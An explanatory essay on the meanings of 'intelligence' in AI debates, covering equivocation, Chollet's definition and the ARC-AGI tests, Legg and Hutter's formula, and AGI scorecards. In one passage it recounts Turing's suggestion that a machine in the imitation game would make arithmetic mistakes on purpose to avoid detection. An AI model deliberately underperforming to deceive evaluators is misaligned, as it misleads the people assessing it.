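# The Meanings of "Intelligence" in Debates about AI: Abstract Reasoning, General Competence and Freedom from Error

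## Three meanings of one word, and the fallacy of switching between them

Intelligence has no agreed definition, and the field of artificial intelligence (AI) developed without one. John McCarthy coined the field's name in a proposal for a 1956 workshop but did not define "intelligence" there, as Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers have since built machines to solve problems, play games and use language, and have disagreed about which of these achievements count as intelligence. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems help to settle long-standing open problems in mathematics while still making mistakes on tasks that seem much easier.

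In debates about AI, people use "intelligent" in at least three senses. Abstract reasoning is the ability to work out unfamiliar problems, such as puzzles or proofs, from their structure. General competence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. Freedom from error means getting things right consistently, including easy things, and knowing when one may be wrong. The word has other meanings, such as understanding, but arguments about what AI can do mostly use these three.

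Each of the three can occur without the other two. A mathematician might prove new theorems but be unable to drive, cook or keep an appointment, and regularly get the restaurant bill wrong. She has abstract reasoning without general competence or freedom from error. The same is true of a program that searches for proofs in a formal language. It may find a new proof, but it can do nothing else, and a separate checker throws out most of its attempts because they are wrong.

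*Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an article from the era of the US Army's mental tests, illustrates general competence with the kind of man everyone knows, who might rank low in a mental test but has still succeeded in earning a living and raising a family. Such a man may make many mistakes and recover from them. Among machines, DeepMind's Gato is a fair example. It could caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, and Loukides (2022), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, called its ability to work in over 600 different contexts an important achievement. Gato did many of those tasks well below an expert's level, and nobody claimed it could prove theorems.

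Freedom from error is the quality we expect of a good clerk. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a "human computer", a person who calculates by a fixed book of rules and has no authority to depart from it. A careful human computer gets the sums right and asks about any figure she cannot read, but she need not be able to solve a puzzle or run a household. A pocket calculator also gets the sums right, and shows an error message when someone tries to divide by zero.

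The three senses also require different evidence. One hard proof, found without help, is strong evidence of abstract reasoning, even if many failed attempts came before it. Evidence of general competence has to come from a range of tasks. Freedom from error is a rate, so it can't be judged from a person's or machine's best result.

### A century of definitions

The trouble is older than computers. During the First World War the US Army tested recruits' intelligence on an unprecedented scale, and in 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the tests in six essays in the *New Republic*, as the website History Matters recounts. A year later, in the same magazine, the psychologist Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* gave a definition that people have quoted ever since: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a starting point, though it sounds circular or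 like a joke. He called the definition narrow, granted that the ordinary meaning is much broader, and wished that psychologists had picked a technical term instead.

Army psychologists had reported that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public took this to mean that the country was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that the figure described only what the tests measured, and that skill and knowledge presumably go on building up throughout adult life. The army had competent surgeons who scored low. When people complained that the tests penalised slow but accurate workers, he answered that if such workers had an advantage, it was a separate ability that the tests did not measure. To find out whether tested intelligence goes with anything else, he said, one would measure both in a large number of people and see how well the results agree.

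Turing tried to avoid the word altogether. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. This question is much clearer, but success in the game depends on answering as a person would, which is not the same as any of the three abilities. In one of Turing's sample answers, the respondent finds a checkmate in fifteen seconds. In another, the respondent takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away. He also admitted that a machine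 might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection very strong.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence purely as abstract reasoning, "The ability to carry on abstract thinking." Most of the AI researchers defined it in terms of achieving goals, as in Ben Goertzel's "Achieving complex goals in complex environments." Legg and Hutter thought that many of the definitions meant the same thing in different words, and drew from them their own definition, about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. None of the seventy defines intelligence as not making mistakes, though the one from Alfred Binet, a founder of intelligence testing, comes closest,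 with judgement and "good sense". Freedom from error enters the debate mostly from ordinary speech, where people say "that wasn't very intelligent" after a blunder.

### From theorems to tax advice

Equivocation is the fallacy of using a word in two senses within one argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. A word with several meanings is harmless if the context makes clear which one the speaker intends, as the textbook chapter *Clarifying Arguments* points out. Aristotle discussed fallacies of ambiguity in his *Sophistical Refutations*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Textbook cases are easy to spot, such as this one from *On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003): bats are mammals, bats have handles, so some mammals have handles.

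With "intelligent" the change is harder to see. Here is an argument with the sense of each use marked:

1. This system proves hard theorems, so it is highly intelligent (*abstract reasoning*).
2. The highly intelligent (*freedom from error*) seldom blunder.
3. So this system seldom blunders, and people can trust its tax advice.

Both premises sound right, but they use "intelligent" in different senses. Proving hard theorems is good evidence of abstract reasoning, and people who are free from error seldom blunder, more or less by definition. Nothing in the argument shows that a system good at abstract reasoning is also free from error.

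A defender might answer that he meant the same thing by "intelligent" throughout. He can choose any sense he likes, provided he keeps to it. The argument is then valid as far as the conclusion "this system seldom blunders", but its premises become harder to defend.

| Sense used throughout | "It proves hard theorems, so it is highly intelligent" | "The highly intelligent seldom blunder" |
|---|---|---|
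| Abstract reasoning | Well supported | Needs evidence |
| General competence | Needs evidence, since proving theorems is one kind of task | Needs evidence |
| Freedom from error | Needs evidence, since a proof may follow many failures | True almost by definition |

Every row contains at least one claim for which the defender has offered no reason. Stoneham analyses equivocation in general this way. He holds that the equivocator's logic is sound on the reading she intends, but that she lacks a reason to believe one of her premises on that reading. So the way to answer a charge of equivocation is to supply that reason.

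The defender could support the step with a linking premise, an explicit claim that having one ability makes having another likely. People can then test that claim. Suppose he says that systems strong in abstract reasoning seldom make mistakes about tax. If this system is strong in abstract reasoning, it follows that it seldom makes mistakes about tax. The argument is valid because it has the same form as "all A are B, this is an A, so this is a B". If he claims this only of "most such systems", the conclusion weakens to "probably", and more specific information about the system could overturn it. An accountancy firm that hires a physics graduate relies on a similar link and may be right to. Moving from one sense of "intelligence" to another is a mistake only when the person doing it has no support for the step.

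OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a very clear case of machine abstract reasoning, but it did poorly on a test of tax research. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Yet on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a set of 193 research questions on US corporate tax, it met every item on the experts' checklist for only 20.7% of questions, the lowest rate of the 18 models tested. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, did so for 49%. Vals AI attributes Astra's result more to short answers that leave out required elements than to false statements. Omissions are a milder fault, but they could still lead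 a client to miss a filing requirement.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, gave models the official instructions and a taxpayer's details for ordinary personal returns, and counted the returns that came out entirely right. GPT-6 got 38% right by itself and 66% with web search. When it translated the tax forms into a computer program and debugged the program by running it, the program got 100% right. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40%, 48% and 92.5% under the same three conditions. The comparison is a little rough, because the unaided scores come in steps of two points and the program scores in steps of two and a half, which suggests that the two sets of returns were not the same size, but the gap is wide enough for the result to hold. The best model was also well short of reliable on DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from a Columbia University laboratory in which agents fill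 in returns and question a simulated taxpayer. It got every checked field right in 64% of cases.

Part of the explanation is that errors on individual lines add up. Working alone, GPT-6 got 83% of lines right in the study by Han and colleagues. If errors were independent, a return of only ten lines would be fully right about one time in six. The actual figure is higher, because errors cluster when one wrong line spoils the lines that depend on it. But a return with even one wrong line is still incorrect. A program-writing system can run its code, find the failures and fix them before anyone relies on the result, much as a proof-searching program can make many failed attempts before anyone sees a proof.

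So the claim that strong reasoners seldom make mistakes about tax is false when GPT-6 answers directly but true, on these returns, when it writes and debugs a program. Anyone making the claim has to specify how the system will work and the date, as well as what the system is good at. When *TaxCalcBench* (2025) first scored models on the returns that the later study drew on, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% fully right. By October 2026, unaided scores had risen only to about 40%, under newer tax rules. Most of the overall improvement came from giving models better ways to work.

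### The same slip in reverse

Critics of AI can make the mistake too. When a chatbot says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a critic might argue that nothing intelligent would say this, using "intelligent" to mean *free from error*. The critic might then conclude that the chatbot is not intelligent in the sense of *abstract reasoning*, and that its successes must be some kind of trick. Nguyen cites the chatbot's error alongside the fact that AI systems solve research-level mathematics problems, and both observations can be correct.

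The unstated premise here is that anything that can reason about hard problems does not fail at easy ones. This has some appeal as a rule of thumb about people, though some mathematicians struggle with a restaurant bill. It seems a poor rule for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. If so, failing at an easy problem is weak evidence that a system can't solve hard ones, and solving a hard problem is weak evidence that it will get easy ones right.

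Mathematical logic shows that for any given machine there are questions it must get wrong or leave unanswered. Turing acknowledged in 1950 that people feel a certain superiority when they catch a machine out this way, but he thought they should not make much of it, since they give wrong answers too often themselves. Loukides was less sure what errors show about intelligence. He asked whether anyone would call a person intelligent who needed five tries to answer a question. Users of the language model GPT-3 often needed that many tries with it. But he also observed that people get facts wrong too, in different ways and for different reasons.

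Some mistakes do count against reasoning. If a system solves a puzzle but fails whenever someone changes the names or the numbers, a likely explanation is that it had memorised the answer rather than working it out, and anyone can check this by trying more variations. A single slip, however silly, refutes the claim that the system never errs, but not the claim that it can reason.

### Why a word of praise invites the slip

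To call someone "intelligent" is to praise them as well as describe them. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, observes that we praise children for being smart and for winning maths olympiads and spelling bees. Winning an olympiad requires abstract reasoning, while winning a spelling bee requires avoiding mistakes, since one wrong letter can eliminate a contestant. We give the same praise for both, and we tend to apply it to the whole child rather than to the particular skill. Similarly, people who have heard that someone is brilliant often assume that he is right.

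Withholding the word works the same way. According to Boring, people complained about their test scores only because they took them as a verdict on their entire mental make-up. Loukides adds that control over the definition has long been a source of power, and cites what Americans wrote in the 19th century about the intelligence of women, Asians, Africans and the Irish. Because the word matters so much, each side in a debate about AI has a motive to claim it or deny it outright. The two sides in an example from Nguyen were talking about different things. The researchers who saw GPT-4's breadth as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually an AI that can do most cognitive tasks people can do) were talking about range. The computer scientist Yann LeCun was talking about reasoning when he said that AI systems were not as smart as a house cat because they could not plan or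 reason well.

Advertising uses "intelligent" as a compliment. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", gave its mathematics score, and promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work. The mathematics score supports the claim about intelligence in one sense of the word, but accuracy in professional work is a different claim and needs evidence from professional work. More careful writers also move from one meaning to another. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), whether a language model reasons like a human "determines what we can trust AI to do". It may well have some bearing, but other things seem to matter too, since GPT-6 got 38% of tax returns right in one arrangement and 100% in another, presumably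 with no change in whether it reasons like a human.

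## The view that intelligence is abstract reasoning and learning

Some people use the word "intelligence" only for the ability to solve problems that our existing knowledge doesn't answer. A doctor who recognises measles is mostly remembering. On this view, she shows her intelligence when she meets an illness that nobody has described and has to work out from the symptoms and their order what could be causing it.

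The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the two abilities crystallized and fluid. Crystallized ability is skill at using what one has learned, such as reading and writing. Fluid ability is skill at solving new problems, and is roughly the same as abstract reasoning. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), Cattell's 1971 theory became a central part of the leading account of human mental abilities.

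Psychologists often test fluid ability with matrix puzzles, a format that goes back to the 1930s. A simple one has three rows of three panels, with the last panel missing. The top row shows a vertical line, a horizontal line and a plus sign. The middle row shows a plus sign, a horizontal line and a vertical line. The bottom row shows a circle with a plus sign inside it, then a plus sign. One rule that fits both complete rows is that the third panel keeps whatever appears in exactly one of the first two, so the missing panel is an empty circle. Adding the first two panels together would fit the top row but not the middle one. Someone who has never seen such a puzzle can work this out, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help.

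The best argument for the view is that stored answers don't seem intelligent, however good they are. A phrasebook contains excellent Mongolian, but nobody would call it intelligent. Chollet makes the same point with the example of an engineer who solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution into a program. The program gets the puzzle right, but it is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" that record a proof. Unlike the engineer, it could not solve a different puzzle.

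The view also explains why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a strong human player is good at learning. In the 1970s many people thought that a machine would need the same general abilities to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and neither the program nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games. The linking premise that whoever plays chess well can learn other things well is reasonable for people, but Deep Blue showed that it is false for machines.

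### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, expressed this idea mathematically. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. He measures these last three by the lengths of computer programs, including the shortest program that does a task well enough, called the solution.

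1. *Prior knowledge* is the fraction of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. It is 0 if the starting state is no help in writing the solution, and 1 if the solution is already in there.
2. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives in practice, divided by the length of the solution and added up over every step. Repeats of a lesson that the system has absorbed don't count, but a slow learner that needs the same lesson a hundred times has to pay for it each time.
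3. *Generalization difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that remains to be written by someone who already has the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in practice. It is 0 if that program also does well enough in the test.

Chollet illustrates the third quantity with points on a line. During training, a system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails in the test, where the point at −0.1 is "true". A longer program that remembers both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task has some generalization difficulty because the shortest rule that fit the training points was not enough for the test.

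A system's score on one task is then roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses of practice the system might go through and over all the tasks in the chosen range, giving more weight to the tasks we value more. Nobody can work out the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not claim to have found the one true one.

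Suppose two programs become equally good at a card game, the first after 100 practice games and the second after 100,000. Suppose also that each game supplies 0.002 of the information in the solution, and that the second program learns so slowly that almost every game still gives it new information. Their experience is then 0.2 and 200. If both started with prior knowledge of 0.2 and generalization was equally difficult for both, the denominator, prior knowledge plus experience, is 0.4 for the first program and 200.2 for the second, so the first scores about 500 times as high. If neither had any prior knowledge, the first would score 1,000 times as high.

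### Does it matter how one learned?

One objection is that the two programs are equally able because they play equally well, and their histories are irrelevant. A publisher who hires a translator wants good translations and does not care whether the translator took two years or ten to learn the language.

Chollet accepts this where the task is fixed and doing it is all we want. But he replies that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, without making the system any better at handling something new. OpenAI's program Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, though it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. If our two card-players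 each get 200 games to learn a new game, we should expect the first to be playing well by the end and the second to have barely started learning.

The objector can strengthen the point by imagining a duplicate of the first program, made after its 100 games. The duplicate has never practised anything, but it plays as well as the original and will learn the next game exactly as fast, so the history can't itself be part of the ability. I think this is right, but it hardly weakens the definition, which gives both programs the same score on the next game because they start it in the same state. The definition measures a present capacity to learn, and the history is our evidence for that capacity. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, comes close to this position. One speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. The other doubts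 that everything we mean by the word comes down to efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

The two remaining questions are how well a system does a task now and how quickly it would learn another. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that definitions based on performance and definitions based on learning measure different quantities. The publisher and Chollet can therefore both be right.

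### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule has turned the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to work out the size of the second and fill in every cell correctly. Chollet allowed three tries.

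Chollet designed the puzzles to hold prior knowledge and experience constant, so that differences in score reflect differences in intelligence. The puzzles assume only what he took to be inborn in people, such as the ideas of an object, a goal, a small number and a shape. The three examples provide very little experience. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles private so that neither a program nor its developers could prepare for them.

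Programs could solve many of the puzzles without much reasoning. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition's entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly in this way. Language models did little better for years, although developers made them more than 10,000 times larger. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which could reason at length before answering, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

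ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. Several rules may apply at once, or each step may depend on the result of the one before. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. No AI system scored above 3% in May 2025.

Scores then rose and prices fell. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $1.90 per puzzle. The human testers had earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus at least $115 for attending. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a search procedure built around the same model reached 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, though failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably raised the cost. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition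 is Pattern-Matching*, describe a small program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 the best entry in the annual competition, an open-source program that runs offline, had reached 91.25%.

Some of this skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, until few of the private puzzles are unfamiliar to it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the name of the test nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the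 colours the test assigns to those numbers, so it must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. High scores on the first two tests are therefore weaker evidence of fluid ability than they look.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on cells, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. The designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games, and made the private games different in kind from the public ones.

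To score a level, the number of moves people need is divided by the number the AI needs, and the result is squared and capped. If people need 10 moves and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more in the overall score. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. The newest results below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
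| Early AI results | 20% (2020) | 3% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| People | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 66% of grids attempted | 42% of plays won (public games) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people won 145 of 342 plays of the public games, or 42%. The claim that people can solve 100% of these games means only that at least two people out of about ten beat each game. The human number of moves for a level is the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 complained that such choices guarantee a high human score and punish machines, and called the contrast with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that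 the designers had picked the statistics to suit their conclusion. The complaint is partly fair as a criticism of the launch publicity. But the same choices also make the recent AI scores more impressive, because a system that scores 100% has finished every game about as efficiently as the people who succeeded, even though most attempts by people failed.

The software around a model, often called a harness, also affects the score. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September when it could carry only its own written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2's 100% came from the second arrangement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings of this kind fair but rules out harnesses made for the test. This distinction seems right. With one custom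 harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game and stayed at 0% on another. The people who wrote the harness had supplied the strategy, much as the engineer did with his puzzle program.

Astra seems to have worked out its own strategies. It invented an algebra-like shorthand for each game and used it to record how objects behaved and to plan several moves ahead. Once it had grasped the rules, it usually needed fewer moves than people, although ARC Prize had expected before the launch that AI would need many more even when it finished a game. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the bill covers one pass through the 55 games in the set. People cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

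Counting moves measures only experience within the game. The denominator of Chollet's fraction also includes prior knowledge, which for a language model includes everything it absorbed in training. People bring a lifetime of handling objects and playing games, but a large model has probably seen far more. Using unfamiliar games limits how much this knowledge helps, but nobody knows how to measure the advantage that remains. Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than most people, but whether it is more intelligent than they are by Chollet's full definition is therefore an open question.

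### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics also test abstract reasoning, since there is no answer to remember. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map made of polynomials can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. These results are very strong evidence of abstract reasoning in any ordinary sense of the term.

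Knowledge, search and checking all contributed. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in April that AI can master a field if the model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. The foundation added that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field, but this seems wrong about mathematics, where people study for years before they can prove anything new. A proof at this level takes both crystallized and fluid ability, whether a person or a machine produces it. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to isolating fluid ability, and models were still scoring below 1% on them when the foundation made its argument.

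Search matters because most attempts fail. On a benchmark of 68 hard mathematical problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two in the main run, for less than $250 and in about 16 hours each. Repeated attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. But search alone does not explain the best results. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample, even though he noted that it is extremely quick to verify. Blind search might find a counterexample like that because a computer can test so many candidates.

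Automatic checking can show a system which attempts to build on during training or a long search, and can later show other people whether to believe the result. It served the second purpose for the local smoothing proof, which OpenAI's models found on October 18. The proof was translated the next day into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the check confirmed it. The unit distance proof relied on human checkers.

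In a post described in The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, Tao doubts that current tools can reach true general intelligence. He also proposes the term "artificial general cleverness" for what they do, meaning the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data. These methods can often succeed, especially when strict tests filter out the failures.

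Tao's distinction, like Chollet's, concerns how a system reaches its answers, and it faces a similar objection. Human mathematicians also guess, try things at random and borrow tricks from papers they have read. If doing so rules out intelligence in a machine, it should rule it out in many of them too. A defender of Tao could reply that people do more than this, and that the difference will show on unfamiliar problems where a system can't freely try things and discard the failures. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test because every wasted move lowers the score. A player who needed three times as many moves as people did would score about 11%. The recent scores are therefore hard to attribute to luck or brute force within the games, though the models may still be using tricks from their training.

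## The view that intelligence is general competence

Many people call a system intelligent if it can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, whether it succeeds by insight, tricks or raw computing power. On this view, a man who scores badly on a mental test but earns a living and raises a family is quite intelligent, while a program that can only prove theorems is not.

The view has the advantage of applying to anything that acts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that covered people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. A list of required abilities, such as memory and imagination, might suit people but leave out abilities that only machines or other animals have. Legg and Hutter therefore treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they turn out to be. They also object that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to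 defining abstract thinking. It is usually easier to tell whether a goal has been achieved, such as whether a robot has cleared the table, than to settle whether a language model really reasons, which experts still dispute.

We value reasoning and memory largely for what they let us do. Suppose a doctor made excellent diagnoses of every disease, familiar or new, by a method that fits no textbook definition of reasoning. Her patients would still get the diagnoses they need, and it would be odd to call her unintelligent.

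The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The machine is awkward for this view because it seems intelligent although it only retrieves stored answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether a system uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided it can solve a huge range of problems. They give a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. They argue that if understanding improves performance, a broad enough measure of performance will reflect it, and they see no practical reason to care about it otherwise.

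This is consistent, but it means calling the table intelligent, which many people will refuse to do. A defender can add that nobody could build such a table. If a machine receives one of ten signals at each step, a table with a row for every sequence of 100 signals needs 10^100 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that handles such variety must generalize from some situations to others. So broad competence is good evidence that a machine does more than retrieve answers, even though the definition doesn't require it to.

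### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's full definition is that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment responds to the actions and sends rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing.

In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins $1 for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is two, which is right 81% of the time. The player doesn't know which coins are in use, so an intelligent player watches the results and adjusts its guesses.

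The formula adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter call the weighted sum *universal* intelligence, and it covers far more than the general intelligence we attribute to one another.

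There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because intelligent people generally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8 we expect 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

The weighting also favours sensible choices over lucky ones. Imagine a man who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds the right answer seems obvious, but in the thirteenth he shoots anyone who says yes. Only a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern survives. Across all environments the sensible player should still do better, because a game with such a twist takes a longer program to describe than the same game without it, and so gets less weight.

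Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | Score in the first (weight 1/2) | Score in the second (weight 1/4) | Score in the third (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist, because the specialist is perfect in the environment with the largest weight. A specialist that was perfect only in the third environment would get 0.125. Deep Blue would also score low, because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

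### How the ranking depends on the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a different language needs one more bit each for the second and third environments. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist still gets 0.5, but the generalist now gets 0.6 × 11/16, or about 0.41, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without such a restriction, the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined earlier by Hutter, which no computer could run but which gets the highest possible score under the weights it was designed for. In one possible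 environment, AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first move leads to full reward for ever. If this environment has 99% of the weight and all the others share the remaining 1%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99. By a related method, Leike and Hutter find weights under which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

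Nobody would choose such weights in practice, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to define program length by the computer with the fewest internal states. Another idea is to allow only languages that are easy to translate to and from a standard one, but Leike and Hutter observe that someone then has to choose the standard.

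Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. Under this standard, which uses no weights, not even AIXI counts as more intelligent than an agent that does nothing.

A defender of the competence view should probably accept that we can't rank minds by mathematics alone, and state which environments matter and how much. If 80% of an employer's work is in the first environment and 10% is in each of the others, the employer should hire the specialist, who scores 0.8 against the generalist's 0.6. A narrower range of tasks is also more practical, because Legg and Hutter's score, like Chollet's, can't be calculated exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011)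 calls their measure only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### "A Definition of AGI"

The obvious range is that of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallized ability, and makes each worth ten points out of 100.

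| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, a tester might ask the system for the name of someone it met yesterday, or check whether it still follows a formatting rule from earlier in the week. The total mixes all three senses of "intelligent", because on-the-spot reasoning is close to abstract reasoning, and four of the ten points for memory retrieval are for not making things up, which is part of freedom from error. Neither model got any of those four points. A system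 that constantly invented facts could in principle lose only those points and score 96%.

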